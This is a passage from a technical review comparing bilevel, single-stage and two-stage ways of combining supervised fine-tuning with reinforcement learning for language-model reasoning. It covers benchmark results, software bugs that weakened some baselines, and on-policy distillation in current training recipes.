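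Training Qwen3-0.6B on the original competition mathematics traces lowered its average score on six benchmarks from 55.62 to 46.07. DART instead raised it to 58.42, compared with 55.98 for GRPO and 56.48 for STaR, which trains on the model's own correct solutions. About half of DART's 2.8-point gain over the original model came from one logic benchmark, Web of Lies. Removing the penalty for improbable words reduced DART's average to 56.9. DART also raised the second model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, from 41.09 to 44.93, but neither experiment shows whether rewriting helps models of the size used for BRIDGE.

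The paper's theorem that rewriting raises accuracy assumes that the rewritten traces are all correct and more compatible with the model, and that more such traces improve learning. Evidence that rewriting helps therefore has to come from the experiments.

### Feedback on a first attempt

*RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (Singh, Sredharan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Bi-NAC, in which the leader is a critic and the follower is an actor. The actor attempts a problem, the critic writes comments on the attempt, and the actor writes a second answer. A checker scores only the second answer.

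Both levels maximise the expected reward of that second answer, so the best critic for a fully trained actor is also the best critic when the two are optimised jointly, and the exact solution is the same whichever level leads. The critic can still change which actor is best, because when its comments are useful, an actor that uses them earns more reward.

The solver adds a value-gap penalty with a penalty constant $\gamma$. The critic's update is $1+\gamma$ times the policy gradient measured with the current actor, minus $\gamma$ times the same gradient measured with an optimal actor. Singh and colleagues replace the optimal actor with a recent checkpoint of the actor being trained. An earlier actor is usually weaker than the current one, so this estimate can have the wrong sign. In practice, the update favours comments that help the current actor more than they would have helped the earlier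 one.

Llama-3.2-1B solved 36.6% of the 500 problems in MATH-500 with ordinary RL, 39.6% with fixed generic feedback, 41.8% with a trained critic but no bilevel term, and 46.6% with the full method. The bilevel term accounts for 24 more correct answers.

The improvement appears at the second attempt. Accuracy rose by 11.4 points between the two attempts, so first-attempt accuracy was about 35.2%, slightly below that of ordinary RL. Bi-NAC trained a pair of models that revise well, but there was no sign in this test that the actor alone had become a better solver. A version in which one model plays both roles scored 46.8%, so the leader didn't need separate weights.

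### The balance between imitation and reward

The leader's variable can be a single number. *AMFT* (He, Feng and Li, 2025) trains a model on a mixture of SFT, with weight $\mu$, and RL, with weight $1-\mu$. The leader adjusts $\mu$ to maximise the reward $U$ on held-out validation questions.

To estimate the effect of $\mu$, AMFT differentiates through a single training step. Write $g_{\mathrm{val}}$ for the gradient of the validation reward. The step moves the weights by $\alpha[(1-\mu)g_{\mathrm{RL}} + \mu g_{\mathrm{SFT}}]$, so to first order

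$$\frac{dU}{d\mu} = \alpha\, g_{\mathrm{val}}\cdot\big(g_{\mathrm{SFT}} - g_{\mathrm{RL}}\big)$$

AMFT raises the weight on SFT when imitation would increase the validation reward faster than RL would. BRIDGE's cooperative gain makes almost the same comparison after its first update if the auxiliary copy has its own training history, but AMFT makes it explicitly, on separate questions, and uses the result to change how much supervision the model gets. However, AMFT applies the same $\mu$ to every trace in a batch and gets no information from validation questions that the model never solves.

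The mixing weight $\mu$ can change the follower's optimum, but if the leader chose $\mu$ based on the fully trained model, SFT would often bring no benefit. If RL could reach its optimum, $\mu = 0$ would already give the highest reward on the training questions, and SFT could help only by improving generalisation to the validation questions. Adjusting $\mu$ is useful mostly because it helps the model reach good parameters within a limited run. Looking one step ahead captures only part of that benefit, although He and colleagues describe the signal as long-term.

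They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and measured average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| RL alone (GRPO) | 48.9 |
| SFT, then RL | 54.6 |
| SRFT, which weights SFT by the model's entropy | 59.5 |
| AMFT | 61.3 |
| AMFT without the validation gradient | 57.0 |
| AMFT without the entropy rule | 55.0 |

The last two rows show that AMFT also depends on an entropy rule, which adjusts $\mu$ whenever the model's predictions become too spread out or too concentrated. Adding the validation gradient to that rule improves the result by 4.3 points, but without the rule AMFT barely beats two-stage training. According to the paper's text, high entropy should raise the weight on SFT, but the formula and algorithm lower it.

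The SRFT score comes from another paper, and the two-stage baseline may be weak, because *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports the opposite ranking. AMFT also starts with a short stage of pure SFT, and skipping it reduces the average to 56.2.

### Reward as the leader, SFT as the follower

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct example of the reversed order. Its method is also called SEAL, but is unrelated to the data-selection method above. Given a passage or a few examples of a task, the model writes a "self-edit", which can contain new training text or settings such as the learning rate. The inner loop fine-tunes a copy of the model on the self-edit, using a LoRA adapter. The outer loop tests the copy and rewards self-edits that improved it.

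The leader doesn't need a gradient through the inner training. Zweiger and colleagues treat the test result as a fixed reward for writing the self-edit, as RL does with any answer. They found PPO and GRPO unstable here and chose a simpler method, which samples several self-edits, keeps those that helped and trains the model to write more like them. With rewards of 0 and 1, this follows the policy gradient because self-edits that fail contribute nothing to it.

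In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B answered questions about passages it could no longer see. Its accuracy was 33.5% after fine-tuning on the passage alone, and 39.7% when the training data also included self-edits the model wrote before RL. After two rounds of RL, the self-edits raised accuracy to 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% from text written by the much larger GPT-4.1. In a second experiment, on visual puzzles, RL raised the share of successful self-edits from 20% to 72.5%. That test used only eight held-out puzzles, chosen because a small model could solve them with the right settings.

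Evaluating each self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds because it required a fine-tuning run. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, tested 750 self-edits per iteration, which would take six to nine hours at that speed if done one at a time. The original model also gradually lost earlier knowledge when it applied many self-edits in sequence.

### Which objective has the last word?

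The follower's objective determines the outcome when the leader has little influence. If the leader can choose the follower's optimum, the leader's objective determines the outcome, even though the follower's objective is still a constraint.

In the earlier example, half the expert traces for a question are correct and half are wrong. If the leader controls an adapter and there is no KL penalty, exact RL reaches 100% accuracy regardless of the SFT objective. If the leader controls an unrestricted learned reward, RL still optimises that reward exactly, but doing so copies the experts, so accuracy is 50%. If the leader instead maximises reward by choosing the data for an SFT follower, it drops the wrong traces and accuracy is again 100%.

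The table compares the designs. Its fourth column describes the algorithms as tested, which often train the follower far less than the stated problem requires.

| What the leader controls | Leader's objective | Follower's objective | Follower's training in practice | Can the leader move the optimum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter (BRIDGE) | Likelihood of expert traces | Reward from a checker | One step per update | No, if RL can cancel it |
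| Reward (Li and colleagues) | Likelihood of expert answers | The learned reward | One run, after the reward is final | Yes |
| Example weights (Shen and colleagues) | Fit to safe answers | Fit to weighted examples | One step per update | Yes, if examples compete |
| Rewritten traces (Sun and colleagues) | Accuracy, replaced by a substitute | Fit to rewritten traces | One run, after the rewriter is final | Yes |
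| Comments (Singh and colleagues) | Reward of second answer | Reward of second answer | Some steps per update | Yes |
| Mixing weight (He and colleagues) | Reward on validation questions | Mixture of reward and imitation | One step per update | Yes |
| Self-edits (Zweiger and colleagues) | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Fit to the self-edit | A short run for every candidate | Yes |

The order also determines which training loop has to finish before the leader's choice can be evaluated, because that choice can only be evaluated through the follower it produces. An RL run takes hours, whereas SFT on a small dataset can finish in under a minute. With SFT as the follower, Zweiger and colleagues could therefore evaluate the results of completed training, while the others relied on single steps or substitutes.

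An SFT follower is limited to learning from the text that the leader supplies. If no available trace solves a problem, reweighting the traces cannot help, and the leader has to search for a solution. DART's rewriter and the self-edits do some of that searching, but in both cases RL improves how the training data is written rather than the follower's own problem-solving.

A leader would have to choose the expert traces and judge them by the reward the model earns after RL to find the supervision that most helps RL. None of the seven designs does quite this. AMFT comes closest because it has reward at the upper level and RL at the lower level, but its leader controls only a single weight and looks one step ahead.

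## Is one training stage better than two?

Bilevel methods link SFT and RL more closely than two-stage training does, which helps only if two-stage training leaves room for improvement. Several papers from 2025 reported that it does, because methods that mix the two signals in a single stage scored higher. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (April 2026), Limozin, Durech and colleagues found errors in the software behind some of those comparisons. With the errors fixed, two-stage training scored much higher than the mixed methods on mathematics.

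### The case for a single stage

One argument for a single stage is that RL makes the model forget what SFT taught it. In *SRFT*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with 350 steps of SFT and then 150 of RL, and its performance dipped when RL began. They suggest that RL was overwriting knowledge from SFT, and that the expert traces may not have been the best solutions to learn from. They also found that SFT moved the model's output probabilities far from their starting point, and that RL then moved them part of the way back.

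The other argument is that RL searches without guidance once SFT has ended. In a run by Chen and colleagues on Qwen2.5-3B, the two-stage model started RL with a higher reward than a model trained by RL alone, but finished with about the same reward. They conclude that the benefit of SFT fades because the model no longer trains on the expert traces.

These observations don't show that one stage would do better. A temporary dip matters little if the final model is good, and undoing some of the effects of SFT may help. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* cites work in which RL partly restored the performance that SFT had cost the model on unfamiliar tasks, but could not restore it fully after SFT had overfitted.

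The evidence also conflicts on the simplest single-stage method, which trains on the plain sum of the two objectives. Fu and colleagues found that it learned faster than two-stage training and did better than RL alone, but Chen and colleagues found that it did worse than RL alone on all three of their models.

Continued SFT can harm performance. When Fu and colleagues ran SFT after RL, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 49.4 to 37.4, whereas running RL after SFT raised the average from 47.3 to 52.5. A single-stage method keeps applying SFT during RL, so it needs some way to limit the damage.

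### Five ways to mix the signals

LUFFY adds an expert trace to GRPO's group, typically one trace with seven of the model's own rollouts. If all seven rollouts fail and the trace is correct, the rewards still differ, so the question gives a gradient. GRPO weights each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability under the policy that wrote it. LUFFY sets the expert's probability to 1, so the weight is the model's own probability $p$, and the least probable tokens count least. To correct for this, LUFFY replaces $p$ with $p/(p+c)$, where $c$ is a small constant. By this reference's calculation, $c = 0.1$ makes the gradient about eight times larger for a token with a probability of 1% and ten times smaller for one at 90%.

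ReLIFT switches between RL and SFT. It identifies questions that the model fails during RL, runs SFT on expert solutions to them, and then resumes RL. It uses SFT sparingly; Limozin and colleagues counted 138 supervised updates in a 500-step run.

SRFT (Fu et al.) applies SFT and RL to expert traces at the same time, along with RL on the model's own rollouts. Two of its weights depend on the model's entropy $H$. The SFT term has weight $0.5e^{-H}$, so imitation counts for less when the model is uncertain. Correct rollouts have weight $0.1e^{H}$, which slows the collapse onto a few answers. Replacing the first weight with a constant 1 lowered the average score by 4.0 points, and replacing the second with 1 lowered it by 2.9. But the SFT weight can never exceed 0.5, so the first test at least doubled that weight as well as making it constant. A smaller constant might have done as well as the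 entropy rule.

CHORD uses a weighted sum of the SFT and RL losses. It changes the overall weight during training and weights individual tokens according to how uncertain the model is about them.

For each question, HPT runs SFT on the expert trace if every rollout fails, and GRPO otherwise. It therefore uses expert traces only on questions where GRPO has no signal, which BRIDGE's separate SFT and RL batches don't ensure.

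The five methods use rules of thumb about when imitation is likely to help, and none of them measures whether a supervised update raises the reward. BRIDGE is instead designed to learn during training when imitation helps.

### Two bugs that weakened the baselines

The first bug was in DeepSpeed, a library for training models across many GPUs. A GPU often can't process a whole batch at once, so the software splits the batch into micro-batches, adds up their gradients and updates the weights. To save memory, developers can also move the optimiser to the CPU, and DeepSpeed then has to copy the summed gradients there. From September 2024 it copied only the first micro-batch's gradients. With eight micro-batches per update, seven eighths of the examples would have had no effect on the weights, without any error message. The bug also affected TRL, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory, three popular training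 frameworks that can use this option.

The second bug was in how OpenRLHF and some other frameworks averaged the SFT loss. They took the mean loss of each small batch and then the mean of those means, which gives the wrong answer if the batches differ in length. Suppose one batch has 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.5, and another has 9,000 tokens with an average loss of 1.0. The true average is 0.95, but the faulty method gives 0.75 because it counts each token in the short batch nine times as much as one in the long batch.

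Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs separately and together, training three models with different random seeds each time. The table shows the average scores of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks and one general-knowledge benchmark after SFT alone.

| Software used for SFT | Average | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 | 0.8 |
| Loss averaging fixed | 49.1 | 0.9 |
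| Optimiser fixed | 53.4 | 0.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 | 0.2 |
| verl, a separate framework | 53.8 | 0.1 |

The optimiser bug accounts for nearly all of the 5.7-point difference. Fixing the loss averaging added 0.6 to 0.8 points, about as much as scores vary between runs, although it also made the training loss steadier. The close match with verl is good evidence that no other large error remains.

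LUFFY trained its baselines in OpenRLHF with the faulty option switched on, and Prefix-RFT, a related method, reused them. The single-stage methods ran in verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed. The optimiser bug therefore lowered the baselines' scores but not those of the single-stage methods.

SRFT's baseline was weak for a different reason. Fu and colleagues ran SFT with a tenth of the learning rate used for LUFFY and ReLIFT, twice the batch size and a different schedule. When Limozin and colleagues tried these settings, SFT averaged 48.3 instead of 53.8. All three settings changed together, so it isn't clear how much of the 5.5-point loss came from the learning rate. With the better settings, SFT trails SRFT by 2.1 points on the same benchmarks, down from 7.6.

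### Two-stage training with the bugs fixed

The main comparison uses about 46,000 mathematics problems with expert traces from DeepSeek-R1. Two-stage training consisted of three epochs of SFT followed by 500 steps of GRPO. Each single-stage method also ran for 500 steps. Limozin and colleagues reran LUFFY and ReLIFT, and took the other single-stage scores from the original papers. The first two columns of scores are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on six mathematics benchmarks and three tests of science and general knowledge. The last column is for Llama-3.1-8B, on five mathematics benchmarks.

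| Method | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, other subjects | Llama, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then RL | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| SFT, then only 50 RL steps | 55.6 | 59.2 | – |
| LUFFY | 46.3 | 58.0 | 14.4 |
| ReLIFT | 48.8 | 56.2 | 15.6 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |

Two-stage training scores 3.8 points higher than the best single-stage method on Qwen and 22.2 points higher on Llama. The two-stage score on Qwen varied by only about 0.3 points between runs, so the lead there is unlikely to be due to chance. On Llama, even SFT alone beats every single-stage method by more than 12 points.

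The training curves suggest why. Limozin and colleagues point out that Llama's pretraining contained little mathematics, so at first the model solves almost nothing and RL has few correct answers to reward. After SFT, the model began RL with a training reward of about 60%, whereas with LUFFY and ReLIFT its reward never exceeded 30%.

On Qwen, RL began above 80%, so the model could never solve at most a fifth of the training questions. That leaves few questions on which RL would need an expert trace. The unguided search that worried Chen and colleagues may therefore matter much less after a thorough SFT stage.

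The comparison is less even than it looks in the table. LUFFY and ReLIFT were each run only once, and LUFFY scored 3.8 points below the 50.1 reported in its original paper. The published Llama results for SRFT, Prefix-RFT and HPT also used a simpler prompt. These differences could change the ranking among the single-stage methods, but even LUFFY's published score is below the corrected SFT score.

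Outside mathematics, SRFT scored 62.5 and two-stage training scored 59.9. About three quarters of that gap comes from GPQA, a set of 198 difficult four-option science questions, on which SRFT answered 11 or 12 more correctly. SFT alone scored 24.6% on GPQA, about the same as guessing, and RL then raised the score to 40.6%. SFT does seem to damage some abilities, as advocates of a single stage argue, but RL repaired much of the damage.

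The claim that two-stage training needs less computation applies only to the 50-step version, which used a higher learning rate for RL. Limozin and colleagues estimate that this version took $3.63 \times 10^{19}$ arithmetic operations, compared with $6.65 \times 10^{19}$ for LUFFY and $8.76 \times 10^{19}$ for ReLIFT. Our own estimate for the full 500 steps, using the same formula and assuming the same average answer length, is about $14.5 \times 10^{19}$, more than twice LUFFY's total. The full version also trained on about 138,000 expert traces, counting repeats, while LUFFY trained on 64,000. The 50-step version is therefore the stronger evidence for efficiency, and it still outperforms every single-stage method on mathematics.

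Limozin and colleagues acknowledge that they trained only on mathematics, with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and that they could not confirm how ReLIFT's and HPT's baselines had been trained. They also note that they didn't try a single-stage method on a model that had already been through proper SFT, so mixing the signals in the second stage could still help.

### What this means for BRIDGE

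Limozin and colleagues did not test BRIDGE. The optimiser bug probably didn't affect BRIDGE's baselines, because Chen and colleagues report training all their models in verl. The loss-averaging bug may have affected them, since verl contained it until November 2025 and the main BRIDGE scores date from October or earlier. But that bug had a small effect, and it could have affected BRIDGE's SFT term too.

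A poorly tuned SFT stage is the bigger concern. The implementation section of Chen and colleagues' paper gives one learning rate, $5 \times 10^{-7}$, and no separate value for SFT. If they also used it for SFT, it was a tenth of the rate in SRFT's weak baseline and a hundredth of the rate that Limozin and colleagues used. SFT nearly doubled Qwen2.5-3B's score and made its answers far longer, but that doesn't show that the stage was long or strong enough. Two epochs on 8,500 problems would also provide only about 17,000 traces, an eighth of the number in the corrected two-stage runs.

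The limit on answer length may also have put two-stage training at a disadvantage. In the corrected Qwen runs, answers averaged about 5,000 tokens when RL began, and the limit was 8,192. The ICML version of the BRIDGE paper gives lower limits of 4,000 tokens for Qwen2.5-3B and 6,000 for the other two models.

Some of Chen and colleagues' own results agree with Limozin and colleagues' findings. On Qwen3-8B, two-stage training scored 45.5, ahead of LUFFY (44.0) and SRFT (39.8) and just behind CHORD (45.9). SFT made Chen and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter Llama worse, whereas it gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama most of its mathematical ability. The smaller model had already been through instruction training, so the two cases aren't directly comparable, but the contrast is another reason to suspect a problem with the SFT stage in the BRIDGE experiments.

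BRIDGE beats two-stage training by 3.8 to 5.8 points on the three models. SRFT's settings lowered its baseline's score by a similar amount, 5.5 points, so a better SFT stage could remove most of BRIDGE's lead. It might also change little, because gains from SFT don't always remain after RL.

### Shaping SFT for the RL to come

In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well scores after SFT predict scores after RL. They trained models on logic puzzles with many variants of the SFT loss, then applied the same RL to each. The variants often ranked differently after RL than after SFT. For one model with 1.7 billion parameters, the best variant after SFT was the worst after RL. That variant trained only on tokens to which the model already assigned high probability.

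Their method, PEAR, keeps the two stages but changes how much each token of an expert trace counts. The weight depends on how likely the model would be to continue as the trace does:

$$G_t = d^{\,T-t}\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(z_j\mid x,z_{<j})}{\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(z_j\mid x,z_{<j})}$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the model that wrote the trace, $T$ is the trace's length, and $d = 0.999$ is a discount that reduces the weight of tokens far from the end. Suppose a token is followed by two more, and $\pi_{\mathrm{data}}$ gave those two probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, while the model in training gives them 0.3 and 0.2. The first token's weight before the discount is $0.06/0.72$, or one twelfth. The reasoning is that RL will train the model on its own continuations, so there is little point in teaching a step that helps only if the model continues in a way it rarely would.

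Multiplying thousands of ratios is unstable, so PEAR limits how much any one token can change the weight. A single later token can lower the weight by at most about 8%, but an unnatural continuation of 125 tokens or more can still reduce it to almost zero.

Compared with ordinary SFT, PEAR raised average mathematics accuracy after RL from 28% to 33% for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math, from 39% to 43% for Qwen3-4B and from 35% to 41% for Qwen3-8B. Accuracy for a fourth model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, rose from 14% to 39%, but much of that gain reflects an unusually bad result with ordinary SFT. Weighting each token only by its own ratio made three of four Qwen3 models worse than ordinary SFT did, so PEAR seems to benefit from also considering the tokens that follow.

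Like a bilevel method, PEAR aims to choose supervision for its value after RL, but it replaces the leader's optimisation with a formula that needs no RL run. Zhang and colleagues also found that another open model's probabilities could be used when those of the model that generated a trace weren't available.

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT*, change the target of SFT instead. Ordinary SFT aims to give the expert's next token a probability of 1. GIFT multiplies that token's probability under the original model by $e^b$ and rescales, so the other tokens keep their relative probabilities:

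$$\text{target for the expert's token} = \frac{e^b p}{1+(e^b-1)p}$$

where $p$ is the token's original probability. This has the same form as the exact solution of RL with a KL penalty, with a reward for matching the expert. Two such steps add up, so a boost of 3 followed by a boost of 2 equals a single boost of 5. Zhao and colleagues use this property to treat SFT as the first part of one long optimisation and RL as the rest. Strictly, this works only if both stages have the same reward, whereas RL actually rewards correct final answers.

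Qwen2.5-7B averaged 59.6 on six mathematics and programming benchmarks after GIFT followed by RL, compared with 55.1 after ordinary SFT followed by RL. For Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 39.1 and 34.1.

The formula does not obviously explain gains of this size. Zhao and colleagues set $b$ to 20 for Qwen, which multiplies a token's odds by about 485 million. A token with an original probability of 1% then has a target of 99.99998%, practically the same as in ordinary SFT. By this reference's own calculation, the two targets differ noticeably only for tokens to which the original model gave a probability of around one in a hundred million or less. For Llama, $b$ is 10, and the difference begins at more ordinary probabilities, around one in a thousand. In Zhao and colleagues' measurements, SFT and GIFT also moved Qwen almost equally far from its starting point, with KL divergences of 0.40 and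 0.39. The improvement might come from variation between runs or from a detail that the formula doesn't capture.

*GIFT* also contains evidence against Limozin and colleagues' ranking. With Qwen2.5-7B, LUFFY scored 56.7 and ReLIFT 56.3, both above ordinary two-stage training, and their lead was more than four points outside mathematics and programming. Lu Ma, one of the paper's lead authors, is also the first author of ReLIFT. The paper's main text does not mention Limozin and colleagues' criticism.

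Zhao and colleagues' two-stage baseline looks weak, however. On Qwen, RL did not improve the SFT model's average score. On MATH500, two-stage training brought Llama-3.1-8B to 39.2%, compared with 78.6% in Limozin and colleagues' experiments. Both groups used DeepSeek-R1 traces, but Zhao and colleagues had only 10,000 problems for SFT. They left the single-stage methods out of their Llama results because those methods did so poorly. That poor performance agrees with Limozin and colleagues' findings.

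### How much SFT should come before RL?

If two stages remain, developers have to divide the training between them. In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split eight epochs between SFT and RL in different proportions. Their models answered questions about disease pathways and drug targets, and the tests included pathways and a disease that were absent from training. One to three epochs of SFT followed by RL gave the best results on these unfamiliar cases. On unfamiliar pathways, accuracy was about 78% with these mixed schedules and 68% to 71% with SFT alone. RL alone also did worse than the mixed schedules.

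More SFT mostly helped on familiar material. In separate SFT-only runs, a small Qwen model's accuracy on familiar pathways rose from about 68% after one epoch to 90% after sixteen. Its accuracy on unfamiliar pathways peaked at around 73% after two to four epochs and later fell back to 68%.

The eight-epoch comparison doesn't hold computation constant, because the model has to generate its own answers during RL. By Limozin and colleagues' formula, an RL epoch with eight rollouts per question takes about eleven times as much computation as an SFT epoch with answers of the same length. One epoch of SFT and seven of RL would take more than nine times as much as eight epochs of SFT. A developer with a fixed amount of computation might do better with a larger share of SFT than these results suggest.

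Fesser and colleagues also varied the adapter size in each stage. SFT worked best with a rank of 256, while RL gained little from ranks above 16. BRIDGE's stated optimisation problem nearly reverses this arrangement, since SFT trains only the adapter.

The value of SFT also depends on the starting model. *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared RL with and without an earlier SFT stage on four models that answer mathematics questions about images. The table shows the gain from adding SFT before each of two RL algorithms, with the models ordered from weakest to strongest. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that skips questions on which all rollouts succeed or all fail.

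| Model | Score before training | Gain with GRPO | Gain with DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3 | +3.3 | +7.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1 | +4.5 | +3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5 | +3.4 | +1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9 | +1.0 | −0.1 |

The strongest model hardly benefits. According to Yu and colleagues, this is because a shortage of correct answers for RL to reward mainly affects weaker models. The pattern fits Limozin and colleagues' results, in which SFT mattered far more for Llama than for Qwen. Yu and colleagues ran SFT in Llama-Factory, one of the frameworks with the loss-averaging bug, so the true gains may be somewhat larger.

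### What developers do now

Large developers have moved beyond a choice between one stage and two. They often train separate specialists in mathematics, programming or tool use, and then have to combine these abilities in one model. According to Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACLArena*, the developers of Qwen3, MiMo-V2, GLM-5, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and DeepSeek-V4 all use on-policy distillation. The student model writes its own answers, and a teacher model supplies a probability for every possible next token along the way. Training then minimises

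$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,z_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,z_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The student gets a correction at every token, as in SFT, but on text that it wrote itself, as in RL, so it can learn to recover from its own mistakes. The sum equals the KL divergence that serves as a penalty in RL, with the teacher in place of the reference policy. The student gets a signal from every question, even if all its answers are wrong. But the method requires a teacher worth copying and access to the teacher's token probabilities.

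DeepSeek-V4 uses distillation from several teachers as the main way to merge specialists into the final model, while GLM-5 uses it at the end of training to recover abilities that earlier stages had eroded. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 is closer to traditional two-stage training, with SFT on filtered answers from specialist models followed by a light RL stage that focuses on safety and style.

Forgetting is a serious problem in these longer sequences. Wang and colleagues trained one model on mathematics, web search, online shopping tasks and instruction following, in that order. Its score on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition rose from 6.5 to 25.8 after the first stage, fell to 6.0 after the shopping stage and ended at 10.2. The loss came from later training on a different kind of task, not from RL erasing SFT, since the mathematics stage used only RL. Mixing SFT and RL within each stage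 would not obviously prevent it.

Wang and colleagues mention no bilevel method in describing these recipes, although they give each model only a sentence or two. On-policy distillation already provides dense supervision while the model trains on its own answers, which is much of what BRIDGE was designed to add. It may therefore be a harder baseline for BRIDGE to beat than two-stage training or the earlier single-stage methods.
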